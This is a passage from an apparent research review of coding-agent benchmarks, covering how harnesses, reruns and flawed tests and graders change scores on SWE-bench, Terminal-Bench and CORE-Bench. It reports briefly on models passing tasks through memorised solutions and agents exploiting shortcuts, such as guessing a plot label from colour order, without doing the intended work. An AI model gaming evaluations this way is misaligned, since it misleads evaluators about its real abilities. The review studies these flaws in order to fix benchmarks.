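Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. For each pair of runs on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other.

| What changed between the two runs | Median share of tasks with a different result |
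|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On the larger set of easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had different results on 7% to 8% of tasks after a change of harness and on 6% to 8% after a rerun.

Liu and Han also found no sign that each harness reliably solved its own set of tasks. For the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved a task in the first run and only one solved it in the second. The same harness succeeded both times in five of these cases, and the successful harness changed in seven. When they compared the two models in the same harness, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 such cases. The files the agent edited were about as similar after a change of harness as after a rerun, but less similar after a change of model.

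However, equal shares of changed results do not prove that two harnesses are equally good. Suppose that task i passes with probability p_i in one harness and q_i in the other. The expected share of changed results after a swap is then higher than the average for reruns in the two harnesses by

(1/N) Σ (p_i − q_i)²

If one harness raised the chance of passing every task by 10 points, the pass rate would rise by 10 points, but the share of changed results would rise by only 1 point. The share of changed results can reveal a harness that reliably wins certain tasks, but it can easily miss a small advantage spread over many tasks. To detect a small advantage, evaluators have to compare average pass rates on a large set of tasks.

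Liu and Han swapped harnesses for four models on up to 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses with the same model, the 90% confidence interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is good evidence that the two perform nearly equally on average, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

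The result is limited to these harnesses and to repairs of Python projects. Liu and Han also gave all three harnesses the same step limit and, for the Qwen models, made Claude Code shorten its conversation history at about the same length as OpenCode. The experiment would therefore partly hide any differences caused by the products' default step limits and history settings.

The reruns also showed that a single run can be misleading. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Anyone who had made only this run would probably have reported a harness effect. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

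### Too few tasks or too few failures

When two harnesses run the same tasks, only the tasks where their results differ help show which is better. In a set of 45 tasks, there are usually about six of these. Liu and Han calculated that a single comparison on 45 tasks would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. Zhipu AI advertises a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code for its own harness, but running each harness once on 445 tasks could not reliably confirm or refute a difference that small.

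Vats and Golev tested models in different harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of them in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. MiniMax's 8-point gap is a difference of four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a very large one.

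The harnesses also had different limits. Goose and OpenHands allowed 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a 15-minute time limit. Eight of MiniMax's failed runs in Goose ended at the turn limit, and about 29% of its runs in OpenCode lasted 40 turns or more. The turn limit may therefore explain part or all of the gap. Vats and Golev argue that such controls are part of the harness. Treating them that way makes sense for choosing a product, but it makes the result less useful for learning why one harness did worse.

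A study by researchers at UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three runs per task. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), success rates hardly changed with the harness, while costs differed by up to a factor of five. Repeating each task reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but a different sample of tasks might still favour a different harness.

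Large task sets can also hide differences between harnesses if the model solves nearly every task. Dan and colleagues compared the harnesses mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on SWE-Bench Pro V2. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%, which leaves few failures that a better harness could prevent. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode.

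The benchmark's Hard subset contains 51 tasks chosen because models from several families fail on them. Kimi solved 41 of these in its worst harness and 45 in its best, a gap of 7.8 points, compared with 1.7 on the full benchmark. Inkling solved 21 in its worst harness and 32 in its best, a gap of 21.6 points. GLM-5.3 still solved 43 or 44 in every harness. High scores on the full benchmark thus seem to have hidden a harness effect for Inkling and perhaps for Kimi, although Kimi's difference of four tasks in single runs may be due to chance.

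Dan and colleagues also broke down the variation in pass-or-fail results by source. Differences between tasks accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the remaining 65% was run-to-run variation on particular tasks. A change of harness could still matter for a particular model, because a small share of the variation can correspond to a sizable gap in scores. The three models' average scores were up to 8.5 points apart, although the choice of model accounted for only 2.7% of the variation. Inkling's 7.5-point gap between harnesses accounted for only about 1% of the variation in its own results.

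### Harness effects that depend on the model

A harness can help one model and hurt another, so its average effect across models can be close to zero even when some effects are large. In Liu and Han's experiments, OpenCode scored lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, probably in part because of cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the same model's scores in these two harnesses were less than 2 points apart, so OpenCode's advantage did not carry over to easier tasks from the same benchmark.

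Arjmandi's small average difference may also combine opposite effects. Of the 80 tasks, 61 were repairs to private repositories and 19 were programming contest problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's own harness than in deepagents on the repository tasks, but 23.7 points higher on the contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these differences average to the overall −1.25 points.

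A pattern this strong would be unlikely if the type of task made no difference (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose how to divide the tasks after seeing the results, so only a new experiment that specifies the division in advance could confirm the pattern. The estimate of the 23.7-point lead is also imprecise, with an interval from 2.6 to 44.7 points, because there were only 19 contest problems. The pattern could not appear with GPT-5.5, which solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

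Arjmandi's overall averages are imprecise too. For Opus, the interval runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so the experiment does not show that the two harnesses are equivalent. The task selection was also unusual. In a preliminary run on 256 tasks, Opus and GPT-5.5, each in its company's own harness, disagreed on 24. Arjmandi included all 24 in the final 80, making them more than three times as common as in the full set. One advantage of the private tasks over public benchmarks is that the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

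The 39-point gap in *Harness-Bench* shows how a model can work poorly with a particular harness. Goose offered a command line and a tool for reading images, but no separate tool for reading text files. Qwen3.8-27B tried to call tools named `read` or `read_file`, which did not exist. Other models read the files from the command line instead.

Yao and colleagues found that Qwen called missing tools on only 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected, so these calls can explain only part of the gap. In other runs, Qwen worked out the right decisions but never wrote the required files. It averaged 8.2 requests per task in Goose and 15.8 in OpenCode. The gap was smaller for complete solutions, which Qwen produced on 17.9% of tasks in Goose and 33.2% in OpenCode. Failing to switch to the command line after an error is arguably a weakness of the model itself, but the score in Goose greatly understates what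 Qwen can do with more familiar tools.

Training may explain why some models depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another, while the same models without that training varied far less between harnesses. But a company's own harness does not always give its model an advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, its lead in Claude Code was about 2 points and not statistically significant after correction.

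*PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long workflows in several languages rather than programming alone, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code but 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1's scores in four harnesses differed by at most 1 point.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on restoring missing functions in 600 repository tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate in Claude Code, at 37.8%, and in OpenCode, at 29.7%, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 tied for first in Cline, at 31.2%. Each model had one attempt per task for this comparison. Opus's 8-point drop from Claude Code to OpenCode is hard to attribute to chance on 600 tasks, but smaller gaps between leading models may not be reliable.

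Yao and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could use these pairings. They picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then compared this choice with a single harness for all models on the rest. The average score changed by no more than 0.14 points, so most of the apparent advantages in average score did not carry over to other tasks. The share of complete solutions rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points, which suggests that some of the advantages on that measure did carry over.

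### Planning and tools within one harness

Swapping a whole harness can show that two products differ, but not which part causes the difference. Fan and colleagues therefore removed one part of their own harness at a time and kept the rest fixed. In the full harness, the model maintains a written plan that the harness adds to each prompt. One version removed this planning. Another removed the separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, so the model had to use a command line instead. The tables show pass rates with a context window of 128,000 tokens.

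| SWE-bench Verified | Full harness | No planning | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral 128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Full harness | No planning | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 13.5% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
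| Nemotron 550B | 44.9% | 46.1% | 50.6% |
| Mistral 128B | 37.1% | 39.3% | 43.8% |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified and cut the share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file from 68.6% to 27.8%. The larger models did slightly better without planning in most cases, but none of those differences was statistically significant. For the 550B Nemotron model and Mistral, planning reduced the cost on SWE-bench Verified by about 30%, mainly because the models did less checking after their edits.

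The smallest model also depended on the file tools. When Fan and colleagues removed them, it often tried to call tools from its training that the harness no longer offered. Such calls ended 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench. The 550B model could combine several operations in one command, and removing the tools produced a statistically significant gain of 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Mistral needed these tools even though it is not a weak model. Without them, it lost 23.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 32.8% of its runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% with the full set. Mistral scored about 3 points above the 550B model when both had the full set of tools, but 24 points below it when both had only the command line. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens at the command line, Mistral scored 6.7 points higher without the file tools, although this gain could be due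 to chance.

These experiments show which part of a harness is responsible for a difference in scores better than comparing products does, but they cover only one implementation of planning and one set of tools, with a single run of each version. Another harness might give clearer instructions for its command line or return more helpful messages when the model calls a missing tool. In Claude Code, removing either the editing tools or the command line left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score on Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks.

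An unfamiliar harness may affect stronger models less. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). Mistral's loss and the 22.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.8 in *PolyWorkBench* are exceptions.

### Differences in cost

Changing the harness can change the cost substantially even when the pass rate stays the same. In Liu and Han's experiments, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. The harness resends the whole conversation at each step, so a long system prompt or many steps can quickly raise the cost.

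Vats and Golev report the most extreme figure, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but it is less reliable. By their figures, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which seems too few for an agent that resends its conversation at each step. In *Harness-Bench*, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000. Vats and Golev's count for Goose may therefore have left out repeated input, and they mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. Arjmandi had to correct a related error in which the software counted stored input twice for one harness but not for the others.

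Cost can affect the pass rate when an evaluation limits spending. SWE-bench Pro's official harness, for example, allows $2 per attempt. Under such a limit, an agent that spends more on each step can take fewer steps, so it may run out of money before it finishes a repair it could have completed in a cheaper harness.

### Comparing harness effects with model effects

Zhang and colleagues proposed that changing the harness often matters at least as much as changing the model, provided that the tasks are long and the models are similar in ability. Liu and Han found that changing the model altered twice as many results as changing the harness, but this does not test the proposal directly because their models differed widely in ability. The weakest solved about 10 to 15 of the 45 hardest tasks, and the strongest solved 36 to 38. The same problem applies to a result Liu and Han cite from *Agents'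 Last Exam*, in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

*Harness-Bench* offers a closer test because eight of its ten models had similar scores. For each of these eight, the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. Within each harness, the best and worst of the eight models differed by 4.8 to 11.6 points. Harness and model thus mattered about equally, as Zhang and colleagues would predict, although single runs inflate the differences in both cases.

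Without Goose and Nanobot, the median gap between harnesses falls to about 3.8 points, which is smaller than the median gap of about 5.1 between models. Even among the remaining five harnesses, Kimi-K3 went from 60.0 in Claude Code, the lowest score of the eight models, to 69.5 in OpenCode, where it tied for third.

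## Audits of the tasks and the graders

If a hidden test rejects correct code, the model will fail the task in every harness. Running the reference solution is not enough to find such tasks because, as in Fetanat's experiment, it already contains the details that the tests require. Auditors therefore compare the task description with the tests, read failed submissions, or solve the tasks themselves.

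### The 2024 screening of SWE-bench

Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description left out too much and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. These flags and a few other problems excluded 68.3% of the tasks, though OpenAI acknowledges that such a strict rule probably removed some sound ones.

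GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. To check whether the new set was simply easier, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long the developers thought a repair would take. Pass rates also rose within these groups, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain the most tasks. This supports the view that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. However, a clearly described task can be easier than a vague one even if both repairs take equally long.

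Some of the excluded tasks were solvable. If GPT-4o passed 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived the screening, those passes account for only about 10.5 of its original 16 percentage points, so it must also have passed roughly 8% of the excluded tasks.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks were found to have serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

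The 59.4% comes from tasks that OpenAI selected because o3 often failed them, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. The machines that run the tests can also have problems, and Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure.

One flawed task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in the diagrams it can draw. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the task description. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests crash before they check anything. In a SymPy task, the official change fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

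OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A model that has memorised a project's later history can therefore pass a test that a better programmer without this knowledge would fail.

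To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked, so another model checked that its questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

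### How a model can pass 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

Deng and colleagues introduced SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 and took the best models' scores of about 23% as evidence of a critical gap between what agents could do and what professional software development requires. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the repositories and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew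 its recommendation of it.

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some solutions can still pass a broken task. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 105 of them came from broken tasks.

Some defects make a task easier. For 69 of the tasks, the engineers' most common label was "low-coverage tests", which means an incomplete solution can pass. Even if the best model passed all 69, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. These defects reduce the chance of passing, but a model may still pick the expected name by luck, infer it from nearby code or remember the official fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it had already mentioned evidence of memorisation next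 to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't tell how many passes each explanation accounts for.

The broken tasks cannot account for most of the early failures either. The tasks that the engineers had not found broken made up 65.9% of the benchmark. Even if all 249 broken tasks were impossible in 2025, a model that scored 23.3% must have failed enough of the others to make up at least 42.6% of the benchmark, which is more than half of its failures. Other parts of the setup, such as the limit of 50 turns, or defects that the audit missed could still have caused these failures.

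### Regrading patches that had failed

The two OpenAI audits relied on judgements about whether tests were fair. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* also tested such judgements by loosening the tests and regrading old patches, in four steps:

1. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and hidden tests. They judged whether every reasonable repair would pass, and a task counted as flagged only if both said no.
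2. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the flagged tests to remove requirements that the description left open.
3. The researchers accepted the new tests only if they still rejected the unrepaired code and accepted both the reference solution and patches that had passed before.
4. They reran failed patches from the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified.

The two judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that had already been classified, they flagged 89% of those that human auditors had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fair. These were mostly clear cases, so the judges may be less accurate on borderline ones. In SWE-bench Verified, the 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the unflagged ones. Strict tests seem to make success much less likely without ruling it out, although the flagged tasks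 also tended to be harder.

Of 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks, 61% passed the loosened tests. The patches were the same, so neither a stronger model nor a lucky rerun can explain this. But loosening any test lets more patches pass, including wrong ones. As a control, the researchers had Claude loosen one requirement in tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

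If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each submission's score would rise by 6.6 to 12 points. The control suggests that the true increase is smaller. One Pylint task had flaws in both its original and loosened tests. The issue asked Pylint to follow a standard that puts program data in `~/.local/share`, but the official fix used a cache folder, and the original test accepted only that folder. All 30 submissions failed the original test and passed the loosened one. However, the loosened test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

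Better tests can raise or lower scores. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes two repaired tasks for which the same patches from Claude Opus 5.5 were run against the old and new tests. In one, the old tests required a particular way of representing text that the description did not ask for. The new tests dropped this requirement, and three patches that had failed now passed. In the other, the old tests covered only some of the error types named in the description. The new tests covered more of them, and a patch that had passed now failed.

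### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues released their repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026. AI agents flagged 200 tasks in two audits, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. Counting changes from earlier automated checks and a final review of the whole set, the project repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89.

| Main defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Removed |
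|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grader or environment | The result does not depend on the code | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | Correct code fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct code fails | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete code passes | 1 | 33 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

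Dan and colleagues changed or removed 66% of the tasks, but this does not mean they were all broken in OpenAI's sense. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only individual change was to the files that run the tests or read their results. Some of these changes matter only when a machine runs short of memory or time. Most of the 119 repairs for missing requirements were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list.

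The engineers' rule for these additions was that the instructions must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but must not explain how the reference solution achieves it. The engineers did not change tests to match the instructions. If the fault was in the tests, they usually removed the task. In one removed task, the tests would have accepted a cache that stored nothing.

Dan and colleagues checked the revised instructions by blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text alone. They kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. One engineer's success does not prove that every careful reader would succeed, since the engineer may have guessed something the text still leaves open.

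#### The fixture conflict

One task asks for a change to the tracing settings in a project called Flipt. The hidden tests use a fixture, a data file that tests read, which in this case is an example configuration. The original grader could fail a correct patch as follows:

1. The model changes the settings code and, as any correct patch should, updates the example configuration too.
2. The hidden tests come with their own edit to the same file.
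3. The grader leaves the model's version in place and tries to apply this edit to it.
4. The lines no longer match, so the edit fails and the model gets a score of 0.

The repaired grader restores the original file before it applies the hidden edit, and the same patch passes. The old grader failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because of conflicts of this kind, and the new one failed none for that reason, so those failures were clearly artefacts of the grader.

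#### The unstated ".app" rule

The second task, in which agents reported `Sample.app` where the hidden test expected `Sample`, concerns a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The test includes an application whose name the scanner cannot read. The original instructions said to keep names exactly as the system returned them, apart from surrounding spaces. Some agents therefore kept the `.app` ending, and others kept the system's error message.

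Under the revised instructions, models must use the folder's name without `.app` and leave unreadable fields empty. No model had passed this task before the revision, and all five systems that Dan and colleagues tested passed it afterwards. Unlike in the fixture example, the models had to write different code, which they could do because the new instructions were more detailed.

Dan and colleagues looked at 27 such instruction repairs. Before the repairs, every combination of model and harness had failed 18 of the tasks. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of the repaired tasks. The same systems were not retested on the old instructions as a control, but chance is unlikely to explain success on tasks that every earlier combination had failed.

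### How much of the rise to 99.4% is due to the repairs?

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in Claude Code, failing four of its 642 tasks. This is 19 points above the 80.3% in OpenAI's audit, but the repairs may not account for the whole difference, because the set of tasks also changed and the two scores may come from different models and harnesses.

Removing tasks can explain only part of the rise. A model with 587 passes on the original 731 tasks would score at most 587/642, or 91.4%, on the remaining 642, even if it had failed all 89 removed tasks. It had probably passed some of those, since the tests for 33 of them checked too little. At least 8 points must therefore come from repairs, stronger models or better harnesses. V2 also restricts network access, which prevents some undeserved passes and tends to lower scores.

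Terminal-Bench allows a cleaner comparison because its maintainers repaired tasks without removing any and ran the same models before and after the repairs. They released version 2.1 in May, with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The table gives scores from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* for each model in its own company's harness and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness. Each cell lists the version 2.0 score first, then the version 2.1 score.

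| Model | Company's harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% → 70.1% | 62.9% → 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% → 58.5% | 48.0% → 51.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73.3% → 79.1% | 64.7% → 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% → 77.3% | 55.1% → 54.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.8% → 66.1% | 37.8% → 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% → 67.1% | 63.0% → 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.4% → 56.9% | 51.7% → 54.2% |

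Scores rose by 4.8 points on average, and the largest gain was 12.1 points. Every task in version 2.1 has at least one successful run. Small changes in the table could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a pattern of 12 gains and two small losses.

The repairs also reversed a comparison between two harnesses. In version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 did better in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code, but in version 2.1 it did better in Claude Code by more than 6 points. Six of the seven models gained more in their company's harness. The reason is unclear, since the maintainers made no changes for particular harnesses.

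*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the changes task by task with 19 combinations of model and harness. Of the 28 tasks, 16 had instructions that did not match the tests, 12 had stopped working properly because outside software or websites had changed, and 8 had problems with the environment or its resources. Some tasks had more than one defect.

Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates. On one of them, `polyglot-c-py`, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Together, the five added about 3.4 points to the benchmark's average score. The old tests had often rejected the models' valid solutions to these tasks.

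Pass rates fell on 10 of the 28 repaired tasks. The largest drop, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on `overfull-hbox`. A faulty installation had left the old grader without the correct data to compare against, so it accepted wrong answers.

The 19 combinations ranked similarly in the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.958, and none moved by more than three places. A benchmark can therefore rank models fairly well even when their scores are several points too low, but the order of models with similar scores is less reliable.

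### Change the test or the instructions?

When the instructions and tests disagree, a maintainer can change either. Buchanan and colleagues mostly changed the tests so that any solution that follows the instructions can pass. They argue that adding the grader's expectations to the instructions gives the model part of the solution. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, had earlier repaired Terminal-Bench by changing the instructions instead. Dan and colleagues also prefer to change the instructions, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures.

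Both methods have risks. A loosened test can accept wrong code, as with `/tmp/pylint`. Longer instructions can make a task easier than the original, and blind re-implementation does not detect this because it checks only whether the instructions contain enough information. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that solving a problem from the original issue and solving it from an edited specification are different tasks. A score on SWE-Bench Pro V2 is good evidence of how well a model implements a fairly complete specification, but weaker evidence of how well it handles a vague bug report.

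The choice also depends on whether the missing detail matters to users. If other programs rely on an exact function name, a developer would normally be told that name, so it belongs in the instructions. If the name is only an internal detail of the official fix, the tests should not depend on it.

### Defects that only strong agents reveal

Some defects are hard to find until models become good enough to reach them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* using CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks require an agent to reproduce results from scientific papers by running their code. Earlier agents often failed because they could not install compatible versions of the required software, so they rarely reached a correct answer that the grader would reject.

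When stronger agents began to finish the tasks, Nadgir and colleagues checked the agents' logs for runs that failed although the agent had done the work correctly, and runs that passed although it had not. They found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had faulty grading, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or incorrect questions, and one had a wrong reference answer.

In one type of grading error, a result appeared unrounded in a text file but rounded in a figure, and the grader accepted only the rounded number. Another task had seemed sound because the benchmark's builders had got the same answer from three runs of the code. After several agents failed the task without any apparent mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

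Twenty tasks also had shortcuts that were visible in the logs, and four of these were among the 15 with errors. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, and an agent could guess it from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. In another task, the agent could get the answer by counting rows in an existing file, without reproducing the paper's results. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found similar problems in the easier versions of CORE-Bench, where code or result files often contained the answer.

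Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the revised version. Princeton HAL, which runs the benchmark's leaderboard, had already declared the original solved after a better harness and some manual corrections to the grading raised the top score. Even on the corrected tasks, scores depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex tool but 51.3% in the benchmark's own harness, so repairing the tasks alone would not have shown what the model could do.

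The same defects matter more for stronger models, as the earlier formula shows. If no wrong code passes, the score is a(1 − e). Suppose faulty tests make every model fail a fifth of the tasks it can solve, so e is 0.2. A model that can solve 10% of the tasks then loses 2 points, while one that can solve them all loses 20. The defects explain all of the stronger model's failures but few of the weaker model's.

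In practice, e varies between models, because defects are more common in hard tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the judges flagged 13% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that should take a developer less than 15 minutes, but 58% of those that should take more than an hour. On Terminal-Bench, 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and the two weakest combinations of model and harness scored slightly lower after the repairs.

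### How reliable are the audits?

Audits can miss flawed tasks and can also flag sound ones. Engineers working with Dan and colleagues checked the 200 flagged tasks and rejected the flags on 45. In 26 of those 45, the AI audit had claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. Removing every flagged task from a benchmark without review would therefore discard some good ones.

Audits also miss defects. Dan and colleagues first had a model compare each task's instructions, tests and reference solution without running any code. They then examined failed runs by strong agents and found problems in 39 tasks that the first audit had not flagged. Some faults appear only when a model writes a reasonable solution that the tests reject.

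Buchanan and colleagues tested their audit method on 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index. The Harbor team reviewed all 34 by hand and confirmed 12 of the method's 14 flags. The team also found defects that the method had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that could give different results for the same submission.

Even a repaired benchmark can contain undiscovered faults. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of CORE-Bench tasks from other scientific fields, then audited and corrected it. After that, 12 more agent runs exposed further errors, and the team had to remove another five of the 24 tasks.

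## What leaderboards, outside reruns and run logs show

Published scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 range from 57.3% to 88.0%, although the model and the 89 tasks are nominally the same. The highest figure is OpenAI's own. According to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), Anthropic measured about 83% and cites a reproduction by the makers of Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, that scored about 81%. The official leaderboard had two results for GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, and the evaluation company Vals AI got three more from its own runs.

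| Evaluator | Harness | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | 88.0% |
| Official leaderboard | Codex | 83.4% |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | about 83% |
| Harbor | mini-SWE-agent | about 81% |
| Official leaderboard | Terminus 2 | 78.2% |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 76.4% |
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% |
| Vals AI | Factory | 57.3% |

These eight results did not come from a planned experiment, so it is hard to establish which difference between the runs mattered. But Vals AI's results are closer to the official ones in Terminus 2 than in the companies' own products. In Terminus 2, they are within 3 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The gap is 9 points for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 26 points for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

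One possible reason is that products have settings an outside evaluator doesn't control. According to Epoch AI's page on Terminal-Bench, some products set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator cannot correct or even detect. Vals AI's runs of GPT-5.5 took less than half as long in Codex as in Terminus 2, which could reflect a lower effort setting in Codex. But an agent that stopped early for another reason would also finish sooner.

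### Same-model gaps on the official leaderboard

The official board listed six models both in their own company's harness and in Terminus 2, with five attempts at each task.

| Model | Company's harness | Terminus 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
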